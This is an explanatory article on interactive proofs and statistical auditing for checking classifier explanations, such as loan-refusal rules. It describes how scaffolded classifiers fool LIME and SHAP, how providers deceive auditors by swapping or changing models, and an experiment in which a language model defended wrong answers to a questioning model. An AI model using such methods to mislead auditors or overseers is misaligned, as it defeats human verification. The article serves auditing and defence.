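# Interactive proofs for checking explanations of classifier decisions

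## What an interactive proof is and why an explanation might need one

In an interactive proof, one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement is true by answering questions that the verifier picks at random. The verifier does not have to trust the prover and can have far less computing power. Computer scientists devised interactive proofs in the 1980s to check mathematical statements, and machine learning researchers have since applied them to explanations of why a program classified something as it did.

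A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "boat" or "refuse". Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing about a single decision by reading them. The people who run classifiers therefore attach explanations to the output, which take several forms. An evidence feature is a part of the input offered as the reason for the label. For example, a hospital's system might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" and outline a cloudy patch in the left lung. A local explanation is a simple rule said to match the classifier on inputs close to the one being explained, such as "for applicants like you, the model refuses anyone who earns under €30,000". Attribution scores are numbers for how much each training example, input feature or component of the model contributed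 to the output, such as 0.6 for missed payments, 0.3 for income and 0.02 for postcode.

### Explanations that hide the real reason

The bank in these examples knows its own model, but the applicant does not. If the model rejects people because of their sex or race, the bank has a strong incentive to give an explanation that mentions only income, and it can produce one with two of the most widely used explanation tools.

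The tools are LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Both test how the classifier's output changes when its input is altered, without looking inside the classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the classifier on each and fits a simple weighted formula to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The formula's weights are the explanation. SHAP also runs the classifier on altered copies, but it uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among the features, based on how the output changes when a feature's true value replaces a stand-in.

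LIME and SHAP can be fooled because their altered copies can be unrealistic. Changing features independently can produce, say, a nineteen-year-old with thirty years in the same job. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) exploits this with a construction called scaffolding, in which a detector is trained to tell real records from altered copies. Records it labels as real go to a biased classifier, and those it labels as altered go to a harmless one. The biased classifier therefore decides every real applicant's case, while LIME and SHAP draw nearly all their information from the harmless one. The paper builds such classifiers on COMPAS (American data on defendants and reoffending), a data set about communities and crime, and German credit records. Race or gender determined the real decisions, but the explanations usually ranked innocuous features highest.

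*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* responds directly to this attack with a defence that uses anomaly detection to identify when a classifier treats altered copies differently from real records. *SHLIME* (2025) addresses the same problem. But defences that work against the attacks researchers have tried may not work against new ones. The opposite approach is to prove formally that an explanation is right, but Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* that formal methods need exponential time to guarantee useful properties of a neural network. An applicant or a regulator would like a check that is quick to carry out and still holds against tricks nobody has thought of. Interactive proofs offer such a check, at least for mathematical statements.

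### The parts of the procedure

The prover is the party, usually the stronger one, that supplies a claim and tries to have it accepted. The claim has to be a precise statement, true or false. The verifier may be a program or a person; it issues challenges and at the end accepts or rejects. A round is one challenge and one reply. (Many textbooks count each one-way message as a round, as do Beame and Ré (2004), in *Interactive Proofs and Arthur-Merlin Games*, so their two rounds are one round in this sense.)

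Two numbers describe how well a protocol works. Completeness is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim when the prover defends it honestly. Soundness error is the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim when the prover can use any strategy. Both are needed because a verifier that accepts everything has perfect completeness but a soundness error of 1. The University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 9* (2023) requires a completeness of at least 2/3 and a soundness error of at most 1/3, and adds that any two constants work if the first is larger, because repeating the protocol widens the gap.

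The verifier's questions must be random. If the verifier followed a fixed script, the prover could work out every question in advance and write all the answers into one document, so the conversation would add nothing to an ordinary written proof. Beame and Ré state this as a lemma that interactive proofs with a deterministic verifier establish exactly the statements that already have short, quickly checkable written proofs (the class NP).

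### A protocol in full: two graphs that differ

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. For example, six points joined in a single ring are not isomorphic to six points joined into two separate triangles. Both graphs have six lines, and every point in both has two neighbours, so these counts don't distinguish them, but the difference is easy to see in a drawing. Looking at a drawing doesn't help with large graphs, and the number of possible relabellings grows quickly, from 720 for six points to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty.

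A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling that turns one into the other. But according to the Ottawa lecture, as of 2023 nobody knew how to write a short proof of non-isomorphism for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs. Interaction makes the problem almost easy, using a protocol from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. Suppose the prover claims that two graphs, G₀ and G₁, are not isomorphic.

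1. The verifier secretly tosses a fair coin to choose G₀ or G₁.
2. The verifier relabels the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover replies 0 or 1, naming the graph that H came from.
4. The verifier accepts if the reply matches the coin, and otherwise rejects.

Suppose first that the claim is true, with G₀ the ring and G₁ the pair of triangles. Relabelling cannot turn a ring into triangles, so H matches only one of the original graphs. A prover with enough computing power will always identify which one, so completeness is 1.

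Now suppose the claim is false, and G₀ and G₁ are both six-point rings with their points numbered differently. Of the 720 relabellings of a ring, 12 leave it unchanged (six rotations, each with or without a reflection). That makes 720/12 = 60 distinct numbered rings, and the verifier's random relabelling produces each with probability 1/60, whichever graph the coin picked. H therefore carries no information about the coin, so the prover names the right graph with probability exactly one half, whatever strategy it uses.

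The same argument works for any graphs, not only rings. If some relabelling t turns G₀ into G₁, then applying t first turns each relabelling of G₁ that yields H into a matching relabelling of G₀ that yields H. This pairs them off one to one, so the two counts are equal and, given H, the two results of the coin toss are equally likely. A cheating prover therefore passes one round half the time. This is weak protection, so verifiers run more than one round, but it holds against every possible prover. Each round only requires the verifier to toss a coin, shuffle a graph and compare a single bit.

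The same trick works without mathematics. A colour-blind verifier holds two balls that the prover says differ in colour. The verifier puts them behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who can see a difference can always tell, but if the balls are identical, the prover can only guess. In both versions, the verifier tests an ability the prover would lack if the claim were false.

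This also helps explain what went wrong with LIME and SHAP. Their questions are random too, but Slack and colleagues' detector could distinguish them from real applications, so the scaffold could treat the two differently. In the graph protocol, a prover with a false claim can study H for as long as it likes and will find nothing in it to exploit.

### Origins, and who gets to see the coins

The idea appeared twice in 1985. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) wanted to capture proofs that a lecturer can explain in class, where listeners interrupt with questions. A proof "written down in a book" must instead answer all possible questions beforehand. Their prover has unlimited computing power, while their verifier must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim.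 The verifier has to trust only its own coin tosses, so it need not trust the prover or know what sort of machine it is.

Their example has the same shape as the graph protocol. The prover claims that a number x is not a square in arithmetic modulo m, where only remainders after division by m count. Modulo 7, for instance, the squares are 1, 2 and 4, so 3 is not one. The verifier picks a random r and sends either r² or 3r², and the prover says which. The first kind of message is always 1, 2 or 4 and the second always 3, 5 or 6, so an honest prover never errs. Had the prover made the false claim about 2, both kinds of message would range over 1, 2 and 4 alike, and it would be back to guessing. (For a small m the verifier could check the claim unaided. The protocol earns its keep when m is huge and the verifier does not know its prime factors.)

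Babai (1985) reached a similar notion in *Trading Group Theory for Randomness* while looking for the smallest extension of ordinary written proof that would cover certain problems about groups of matrices. In the story that accompanies the definition, the verifier is King Arthur, who is intelligent but impatient, and the prover is Merlin, a wizard of unlimited ability whom Arthur does not trust. The names are still used, including in work on classifiers.

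The technical difference between the two systems is whether the prover sees the verifier's coin tosses. In the system of Goldwasser and colleagues, the tosses are private, and the prover sees only the messages the verifier computes from them. In Babai's system the tosses are public, and Merlin sees each one as soon as Arthur makes it, but not before. The graph protocol is not sound with public coins, because a prover who saw which graph the coin had picked could just repeat it back, and the soundness error would rise from one half to 1.

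Surprisingly, Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) proved in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* that systems with private coins and systems with public coins can establish the same statements. For graph non-isomorphism, the public-coin proof relies on counting. Take two graphs on n points, neither of which has any symmetry, and consider the set of all numbered graphs isomorphic to one or the other. The set has 2·n! members if the two graphs are not isomorphic and n! if they are. Arthur openly draws a random function that assigns numbered graphs to a suitable number of bins, and names one bin. Merlin must produce a member of the set that falls in that bin, together with the relabelling that shows it belongs to the set. He succeeds noticeably more often when the set is twice as large. Seeing the coins does not help Merlin cheat, because the input graphs determine the size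 of the set before Arthur draws anything.

Arnon and Rothblum (2021) note in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* that the conversion can slow the honest prover by more than any polynomial factor. This hardly matters in pure theory, where the prover has unlimited computing power, but it matters for a bank defending its loan model, because the bank's computing power is limited.

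Randomness also limits whom an interactive proof can convince, which should matter to an auditor. Babai and Moran (1988) describe a proof as a process of convincing a distrustful party, and observe that a third party will find the outcome hard to accept because the verifier must toss the coins. Unlike a written proof, which convinces anyone who reads it, a transcript of challenges and correct replies is not convincing on its own, since the prover may have known the challenges in advance or made up the whole exchange. A bank that checks its own explanations and sends the regulator the log has therefore provided very little evidence. Babai and Moran suggest using a random string that everybody has agreed to trust, such as the output of a Geiger counter, or a committee of coin-tossers with at least one honest member.

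### Proofs and arguments

The guarantees described so far hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but many protocols in use offer weaker guarantees. In *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, Brassard and Crépeau (1990) proposed the word "argument" for a protocol in which the verifier's confidence rests on an assumption, usually about what the prover can compute. In one protocol they discuss, a prover who could factor large numbers very quickly could convince the verifier of a false statement. No method for doing so was known, but nobody had proved that none exists. Other protocols rely on a physical assumption, or on the assumption that two provers who agreed on a strategy beforehand cannot communicate during questioning.

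An argument is not a second-rate proof, and Brassard and Crépeau objected strongly to the label "pseudo-proof". No real company has unlimited computing power. Timing also helps the verifier, because a cheating prover has to break the assumption while the protocol is running, and a method that needs months of supercomputer time is too slow. Still, anyone who relies on an argument should be able to name its assumptions. The guarantee that Wäldchen and colleagues give for trained classifiers is similarly conditional, since it depends on how skilled a deceiving prover is compared with a helpful one.

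### Exact statements and rough explanations

Unlike the claim that two graphs are isomorphic, an explanation of a classifier is seldom simply true or false. If the bank's income rule agrees with its model for 97 of every 100 similar applicants, whether the rule is "true" depends on how much disagreement one tolerates and which applicants count as similar. In the graph protocol, an honest prover never gives a wrong answer, so the verifier can reject the claim after a single wrong answer. When a claim is approximate, even an honest prover fails some challenges, and the verifier has to distinguish tolerable failure from deceit. The same problem arises with evidence features. Wäldchen and colleagues remark that for many classification problems, no strategy achieves both perfect completeness and perfect soundness when the evidence has to stay small.

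An explanation also has to be useful to somebody. After the graph protocol, the verifier is convinced that the graphs differ but may have no idea how they differ. Cryptographers deliberately design zero-knowledge proofs to withhold this kind of information, but a proof that did so would not explain a decision to a refused applicant. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) takes the purpose of an explanation to be helping its user understand the system to some extent and then use what they have learned, for example to confirm that the system behaves as expected or to find out what would have to change for a better result. A person can do that only with a fairly short explanation, and a rule short enough for the applicant to act on will usually mispredict the bank model's decisions for some similar applicants.

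## Stating an explanation as a claim that a random challenge can refute

Suppose a bank tells an applicant, "The loan was refused because of high debt." She can check that her debts are high and that the bank refused her, but neither fact shows that the debt caused the refusal. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares her to a person turned away from a club, supposedly for wearing white shoes. The person's shoes are white, but the bouncer may have acted on skin colour.

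Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation can never expose such a lie. The bank can decide by any method it likes, then invent a model that doesn't use sex or race but gives the same decision for this applicant, and explain that model instead. Half of all models that don't use sex or race will do, because reversing all the outputs of one produces another, and exactly one of the two gives the bank's decision for this applicant.

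The bouncer's story collapses when somebody else walks in wearing white shoes. A reason becomes refutable once it commits the bank to something about other people, so the bank has to restate it as a rule: "applicants with a debt ratio above 0.6 are refused". (The debt ratio here is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income.)

### The population and the exceptions

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, measure how well such a rule holds by the explanation's sufficiency. This is the share of inputs with the stated property that get the same prediction as the input being explained, and the other inputs with that property are exceptions to the rule.

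That share depends on which cases one counts. Say 10,000 people applied for a personal loan in 2025, and 1,000 of them had a debt ratio above 0.6. If the bank approved 200 of those 1,000, the rule fails for 20 per cent of the people it covers, but the bank could report exceptions of 2 per cent by dividing by all applicants. The share can also change with the population when the model stays the same. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which might be reasonable in North America but not in Australia.

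The verifier must also be able to tell which applicants the rule covers. "Debt ratio above 0.6" makes this clear, but a set of LIME weights usually comes with no statement of how far from the applicant it applies. If the bank gave a reason that fits only that applicant, such as "because it is you", no other case could contradict it.

A rule can also hold when its condition has no effect on the decision. If the bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants whatever their debts, then the rule "applicants born on a Tuesday are refused" will also have about 2 per cent exceptions. A careful verifier will therefore ask for a companion claim about applicants at or below 0.6.

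The main claim is now that this version of the model refuses at least 98 per cent of the 1,000 people who applied for a personal loan in 2025 with a recorded debt ratio above 0.6. The claim is true if the model approves 20 or fewer of them, and counts as false if it approves 100 or more (10 per cent).

### Why there must be a gap

Between 20 and 100 approvals, the claim counts as neither true nor false, and the verifier may accept or reject it. A single cut-off would not work. If it were 5 per cent, 50 approvals would make the claim true and 51 would make it false. A verifier who reads a sample of the files would accept in both cases with almost the same probability, because one extra approval among 1,000 files hardly changes the sample. Completeness would then barely exceed soundness error. A sample can distinguish 2 per cent from 10 per cent far more easily.

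*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) allows a similar tolerance. Its auditor estimates how many of a provider's explanations have too many exceptions, and is allowed to misjudge explanations close to the threshold on either side.

Real rules can fall in the gap. Dasgupta and colleagues examined two rules for the census record of a 38-year-old man in farming or fishing whose income a model had predicted to be $50,000 or less. The looser rule covered 7,438 people and had 389 exceptions, or 5.2 per cent. The stricter one covered 1,690 and had 35, or 2.1 per cent, which would just miss the bank's standard. One of the stricter rule's conditions is a ceiling on the record's statistical weight in the census, which is not a plausible reason for a man's income.

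Choosing the two percentages means judging how many approved exceptions are acceptable. Both sides should agree on them before anyone opens a file, because a bank that has already seen six exceptions in a hundred will be inclined to accept 6 per cent.

### Fixing the model, the list, the draw and the source of answers

The model has to be fixed before the verifier draws a sample. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a lending company that answers every question honestly and then changes its model. The auditor knows only that the new model agrees with the recorded answers. Sampling at random does not solve this problem. If the verifier draws 100 of the 1,000 files and finds 100 refusals, the bank can then install a model that refuses those 100 people and approves the other 900. The new model agrees with every recorded answer, but the rule is now wrong for 90% of the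 files.

Yan and Zhang's remedy is to choose the questions so that any model consistent with the answers must have nearly the same value of the property under audit. The auditor must know which family of models the company uses, and that family must not be too flexible. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) derives conditions under which no efficient audit of this kind exists, and its experiments link the difficulty to the model's capacity, roughly how many different patterns it can fit. A simpler remedy is to require the bank to deposit a copy of the model, or a cryptographic commitment to it, before the draw. Any later version then needs a new claim. Models also change while people are studying them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during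 which the algorithm changed without notice.

The verifier should take the list of possible challenges, including the ratios, from records that the bank can no longer alter. If the bank compiles the list itself, it can leave out exceptions to the rule, and if it can still edit the files, it can change a ratio from 0.63 to 0.59 so that the rule no longer covers an approval that contradicts it. Real applicants also make better challenges than invented ones, which a scaffolded classifier could detect.

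The verifier then draws files from the list, and the bank must not be able to predict which ones. Suppose the model approves 100 of the 1,000, so that the claim is false. If the bank knows which 50 files the verifier will open, it needs to falsify only about five answers to hide every exception in the sample. If it doesn't know, it must falsify 80 of the 1,000 answers to bring the exceptions down to 2 per cent. Godinot and colleagues describe a real case of predictable checks, from a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what they turned up. The regulators then found fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

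Godinot and colleagues also calculate how few false answers a provider needs to cheat an audit when it knows which questions will be checked. In a fairness audit with 200 questions about each of two groups, one false answer changes a group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two false answers hide a disparity of one point. Their protocol makes the provider answer a much larger set of questions and commit to the answers through a digest, a short string computed from all of them. The auditor then reads only some of the answers, using a cryptographic method that hides from the provider which ones were read.

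The verifier also needs a way to learn what the model really decides. If its only source is an interface that the bank has built for auditors, the bank can connect that interface to a different model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes the best version of this cheat, in which the platform answers from a substitute that passes the test while changing as few real decisions as possible. According to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), an auditor with no other source cannot detect the switch and learns only whether the interface complies.

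The loan verifier can do better by running the deposited copy itself and comparing the results with refusal letters and payments to make sure that the copy is the model the bank used. If the bank will not release a copy, the verifier can mix in questions whose true answers it already has from the bank's public service. This check is more likely to catch a dishonest provider that is forced to lie more often. By Godinot and colleagues' formula, 20 such questions that the bank cannot recognise would expose it about 10 per cent of the time if it gave two false answers among 400, and about 88 per cent of the time if it gave 40.

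### How often a false claim survives one round

The false-pass bound is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim survives one round, whatever the prover does. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) derives it for a language model's claim that a conference schedule it wrote has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser breaks the claim into a complete list of J requirements, such as that Lee's two sessions do not overlap. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement uniformly at random and checks it against fixed records.

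If the schedule has a conflict, at least one of the J requirements fails. The draw hits a failing requirement with probability at least 1/J, and then the check fails however persuasive the reply. So a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − 1/J. Each draw is fresh, so the same bound holds after any earlier exchange. (It assumes that the organiser reads the records correctly.)

When the list of requirements is long, the bound on a false claim's chance of passing a round is weak. If the bank claimed that its rule had no exceptions among 1,000 applicants, the bound would be 0.999. But if k of the J requirements fail, the chance of passing is 1 − k/J, and the tolerance gap guarantees that k is large whenever the claim is false. With at least 100 exceptions among 1,000 applicants, the bound falls to 0.9. The tolerance gap adds no work for the bank, but the verifier gives up any assurance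 of catching a bank with 60 exceptions. An honest bank with 20 exceptions will also fail 2 per cent of rounds, so the verifier has to count failures rather than reject the claim after one.

### Letting some questions follow the conversation

A person checking a schedule or a loan model will want to pursue whatever looks odd, but then the prover's answers influence the next question, and a clever prover can lead the verifier towards files that are in order. Questions chosen this way may never reach an exception, so they give no bound on the probability of a false pass.

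Zhang and colleagues solve this by reserving a share of the questions for random checks. Before each round the verifier fixes a probability λ. With probability λ it asks a randomly drawn question, which catches a false claim with probability at least ρ. Otherwise it asks whatever it likes. The prover sees the question but not which method produced it. In the worst case the free questions catch nothing, so a false claim passes with probability at most

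λ(1 − ρ) + (1 − λ) = 1 − λρ.

For a schedule of 100 requirements with a fifth of the questions reserved for random choice, that comes to 1 − 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.998, compared with 0.99 if every question were random. The free questions may catch far more in practice, but the verifier cannot rely on this without a separate proof.

The scheme suits a schedule better than a loan rule. A single conflict refutes the claim that a schedule has none, however the organiser found it. But the bank's claim allows up to 20 exceptions, so a verifier who goes looking for them will find some even if the claim is true. Only the random draws give evidence of how common exceptions are, so the loan verifier should count them separately from the free questions. The verifier can still use the free questions to come up with new claims. If the approved exceptions all seem to be relatives of bank staff, the verifier can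 ask the bank to state a rule about relatives and test that rule with fresh draws.

### Four claims that sound alike

When the bank cites high debt, a listener may take this to mean that the refusal was correct, that the debt rule predicts the model's decisions, that debt is informative about who will default, or that the model used debt internally. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

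Challenges that use only the model's inputs and outputs cannot refute the claim that the decision was correct. The bank wants to refuse people who would not repay, and the model's outputs are not evidence of who would. Checking who would repay requires records of whether borrowers repaid, which do not exist for applicants who never got a loan.

The claim set up above is that the rule predicts the decision, and random challenges can refute it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call this kind of agreement between a rule and a model's decisions necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation, because a provider can give an explanation that closely matches its model and still misleads. For example, debt might predict refusals only because indebted applicants tend to live in postcodes that the model penalises.

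Evidence is informative if it reduces uncertainty about the true class, here "will default", rather than about the model's label. Wäldchen and colleagues measure this by precision, the share of inputs containing the feature that belong to the class it is offered as evidence for, and by mutual information, how much knowing that the feature is present reduces uncertainty about the class. If half of all applicants default, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A feature with precision 0.5 is uninformative because it leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit, while one with precision 0.9 cuts it to about 0.47 bits.

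A verifier can classify accurately even when the features it sees carry no information about the class. In Wäldchen and colleagues' example, sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of boats and of islands, but the prover shows the verifier only sea for boats and only sky for islands. The verifier then classifies every picture correctly. A bank could do the same by highlighting the debt line on every refusal and the employment line on every approval. A clerk could then reproduce all the decisions by checking which line is highlighted, without reading the figures. Random challenges can expose this if the verifier has the true classes. The verifier draws inputs that contain the feature, whether or not the prover chose to show it, and counts how many belong to the class.

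The claim that the model internally used the evidence is the hardest to test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation of how the network computed a simple logical function. They found many subnetworks that reproduced the whole network's behaviour without error. Several incompatible algorithms also matched the network perfectly when the researchers altered its internal values. A list of loan decisions will not identify the mechanism in a large network if even these tests cannot identify it in a tiny one.

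Inputs and outputs can still refute a related denial. If the bank says that its decisions do not depend on sex, a verifier can refute this with one pair of applications that differ only in sex but get different decisions from the fixed model. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair, and show that every model whose decisions depend on a forbidden feature has at least one. Finding one can take many attempts. They trained 30 neural networks on German credit records and swapped details between real customers. Swapping employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status together changed 4.25 per cent of decisions on average. Swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27 per cent, or about one in 370, so a verifier who tried a hundred such swaps and saw no change would have learned very little.

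## How many rounds are needed

If swapping sex and marital status changes a model's decision 0.27 per cent of the time, one swap fails to reveal the dependence with probability 0.9973, and a hundred swaps all fail to reveal it with probability 0.9973¹⁰⁰, or about 76 per cent. The verifier needs 1,109 swaps to reduce this probability to 5 per cent.

Raising 0.9973 to a power works here because the model stays fixed and each swap is drawn independently. Unlike a fixed model, a prover that replies to questions remembers earlier rounds and may change its tactics. The probabilities for each round still multiply, but only under a condition that is easy to get slightly wrong.

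### Why the chances multiply

The condition is that a false claim passes the next round with probability at most q, whatever happened in the rounds before it. Take q = 0.9 and imagine 10,000 reviews of the same false claim. On average, at most 9,000 of them get past the first round. Their histories differ, and the prover may have learned something from each, but the condition covers every history separately. Each surviving review therefore has at least one chance in ten of ending in the second round, and at most 8,100 get past that. In general,

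P(pass k rounds) ≤ q × P(pass k − 1 rounds) ≤ … ≤ qᵏ.

An adaptive prover gains nothing because the bound already allows for the best reply it could give after any history.

The rounds need not be independent either. Suppose the model approves 100 of the 1,000 high-debt applicants, so the bank's claim is false, and the verifier draws files without putting any back. Each refusal it draws slightly raises the share of approvals among the remaining files, so the rounds affect one another. The chance of drawing another refusal falls from 900/1,000 to 899/999 and so on, and never exceeds 0.9. The verifier has a 4.5 per cent chance of drawing 29 refusals in a row and missing the false claim, slightly less than the 4.7 per cent (0.9²⁹) if the rounds were independent.

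Repeating rounds may not reduce a false claim's chance of surviving, even if each round, taken alone, has a pass probability of at most q. For example, a verifier could draw one file and ask about it 29 times. Each round has a pass probability of 0.9, but if the first passes, they all do, so the false claim survives the whole review with probability 0.9.

The bound must also hold for every strategy, so a failure rate measured against particular cheating strategies can't replace it, because a better strategy could succeed more often. In one such test, Zhang and colleagues instructed a language model to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions while a second model questioned it. The second model accepted 12 of the wrong answers, and 18 when the first was also told that its questioner was a smaller model.

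### The number of rounds

To keep the soundness error at or below a target δ, the verifier needs qᵏ ≤ δ. The smallest sufficient k is

k = ln(1/δ) / ln(1/q), rounded up to a whole number.

| Chance of catching a false claim in one round (1 − q) | Rounds for an error of 0.05 | Rounds for 0.01 | Rounds for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 132 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
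| 0.002 | 1,497 | 2,301 | 6,901 |

Reducing the error from one in twenty to one in a million makes it 50,000 times smaller but takes less than five times as many rounds. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can prove statements to a verifier program, and allows a soundness error of at most 2⁻²³, about one in 8.4 million. The graph protocol reaches that in 23 rounds.

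Weak checks need many rounds, because the number of rounds grows in inverse proportion to the chance of detection in each round. When that chance is small, reaching an error probability of 0.05 takes roughly 3 divided by the chance, and reaching one in a million takes roughly 14 divided by it. A verifier with time to spare should therefore look for a better check before adding rounds.

In the conference schedule example, if one of 100 requirements fails, a random draw finds it with probability 0.01, so the organiser needs 299 draws, about three times the number of requirements. The last row of the table is for an organiser who reserves only a fifth of the questions for random draws. Zhang and colleagues assume an organiser who reads the records correctly nine times in ten, which raises the two figures to 332 and 1,663. They note that an organiser who made no mistakes could instead check all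 100 requirements once. Random rounds are useful when a false claim has many faults, as the tolerance gap guarantees for the loan rule, or when there are too many possible challenges to check them all.

### When an honest bank fails some rounds

So far one failed round has meant rejection, but that rule cannot apply to the loan claim, which counts as true with up to 20 approvals among the 1,000 files. If an honest bank has exactly 20, the probability that 29 draws include no approvals is 0.98²⁹, or about 56 per cent. The rule that accepts only 4.7 per cent of false claims would therefore reject this true one 44 per cent of the time.

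The verifier should instead fix the number of draws and the number of exceptions it will tolerate. Suppose it draws 100 times, each time from the full list, runs the deposited copy of the model on each draw, and accepts the claim if it finds at most 5 approvals. The number of approvals it finds follows the binomial distribution. If the list contains 20 approvals, the verifier expects to find 2, and the probability that it finds 6 or more and rejects a true claim is 1.5 per cent. If the list contains 100, it expects to find 10, and the probability that it finds 5 or fewer and accepts a false claim is 5.8 per cent. These two cases are the edges of the gap, and the probability of error shrinks as the number of approvals in the list falls below 20 or rises above 100.

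Changing the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. Allowing only 4 exceptions cuts false acceptance to 2.4 per cent but raises false rejection to 5.1 per cent, while allowing 6 gives 11.7 per cent false acceptance and 0.4 per cent false rejection. The verifier has to draw more files to reduce both.

The binomial figure for false claims also holds against a prover that adapts its replies, as long as each round fails with probability at least 0.1 regardless of earlier rounds. If we randomly discard just enough failures that each round has one left with probability exactly 0.1, regardless of earlier rounds, the number left follows the binomial distribution. The verifier counts at least that many failures, so its probability of counting 5 or fewer is no higher than the binomial figure.

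A Chernoff bound gives the general pattern without a sum over binomial terms. Let b be the lowest failure rate of a false claim and τ the share of failures that the verifier tolerates, with τ below b. Then a false claim gets through k rounds with probability at most

e^(−k·D(τ, b)), where D(τ, b) = τ ln(τ/b) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − b)).

The same formula bounds the probability of rejecting a true claim if b is now the highest failure rate of a true claim and τ is the smallest share of failures that leads to rejection. For the 100 draws above, the bounds are 19 per cent for false acceptance and 7 per cent for false rejection. These are well above the exact values, so the binomial sum is better for small reviews. But the exponent grows with k, so the errors still fall exponentially. With 300 draws and at most 15 exceptions allowed, the bounds are 0.7 and 0.3 per cent.

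A narrower gap requires many more draws. If the parties had agreed that 4 per cent of exceptions makes the claim false, instead of 10, the verifier would need roughly 800 draws to hold both errors to 5 per cent, and sampling would save little over reading all 1,000 files.

### Stopping when there is enough evidence

A verifier can't stop whenever the results look good, so finding no exceptions in 60 draws doesn't by itself justify stopping. Suppose the verifier accepts a claim as soon as the share of exceptions so far is below 5 per cent. At a bank with 100 approvals, the first file drawn is a refusal nine times out of ten. The share of exceptions is then zero, so the verifier accepts a false claim after reading one file.

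Researchers do make this mistake. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about it back to the 1940s. They cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56 per cent of whom admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

Zhang and colleagues replace the fixed number of rounds with a running evidence value that starts at 1. Before each round, the verifier fixes q for that round's check. If the check passes, the verifier multiplies the value by 1/q. If the check fails, the value drops to 0 and the verifier rejects. The verifier accepts once the value reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for an error of 0.05, and rejects if it runs out of rounds first.

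If q is always 0.9, the value reaches 20 after 29 passes, as in the table. The rule becomes useful when the checks differ in strength. For example, three passes at q = 0.5 bring the value to 8, and nine more at q = 0.9 bring it to 20.6, so twelve rounds are enough. The verifier can choose each check based on earlier answers. It can also ask for clarification without changing the value, though each such question uses up a round.

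The probability that a false claim is ever accepted is at most δ. The proof takes three steps and uses an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939.

1. Suppose the claim is false and the value now stands at M. The next check passes with probability at most q, which takes the value to M/q, and otherwise the value falls to 0. Its average after the round is therefore at most q × M/q = M. Whatever has happened so far, the value does not grow on average.
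2. Freeze the value when the review ends, for whatever reason. A frozen value doesn't change, and a live one doesn't grow on average, so the average final value over all possible reviews is at most the starting value, 1.
3. Every review that ended in acceptance has a final value of at least 1/δ, and no review has a negative one. The average is therefore at least P(accept) × 1/δ. Since it is also at most 1, P(accept) is at most δ.

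Ramdas and colleagues explain such values as a gambler's money. The verifier bets €1 that the check will pass, at odds that are no better than fair if the claim is false, and after each win it bets everything it has again. If the claim is false, the verifier has at most a one in twenty chance of ever turning €1 into €20, no matter how it chooses when to stop.

*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that Ville's inequality does not by itself justify changing the later part of an experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, the verifier can do so because the first step of the proof holds for any check it picks, provided it has a justified q and fixes q before the round. If the verifier revised q after hearing the answer, the guarantee would no longer hold.

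The true error is often below δ. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) gives an identity that accounts for the whole difference. If b is the acceptance level and p is the probability of reaching it, then 1 equals bp plus three terms: the average overshoot, the average loss of value from checks that are harder to pass than q allows, and the average value left in reviews that never reached b. For a bank with exactly 100 approvals, 29 passes take the value to 21.2 instead of 20. Here bp is 0.94, the overshoot accounts for the other 0.06, and the true error is 4.7 per cent. With 200 approvals, the loss from harder checks is close to 1, and the true error is 0.15 per cent.

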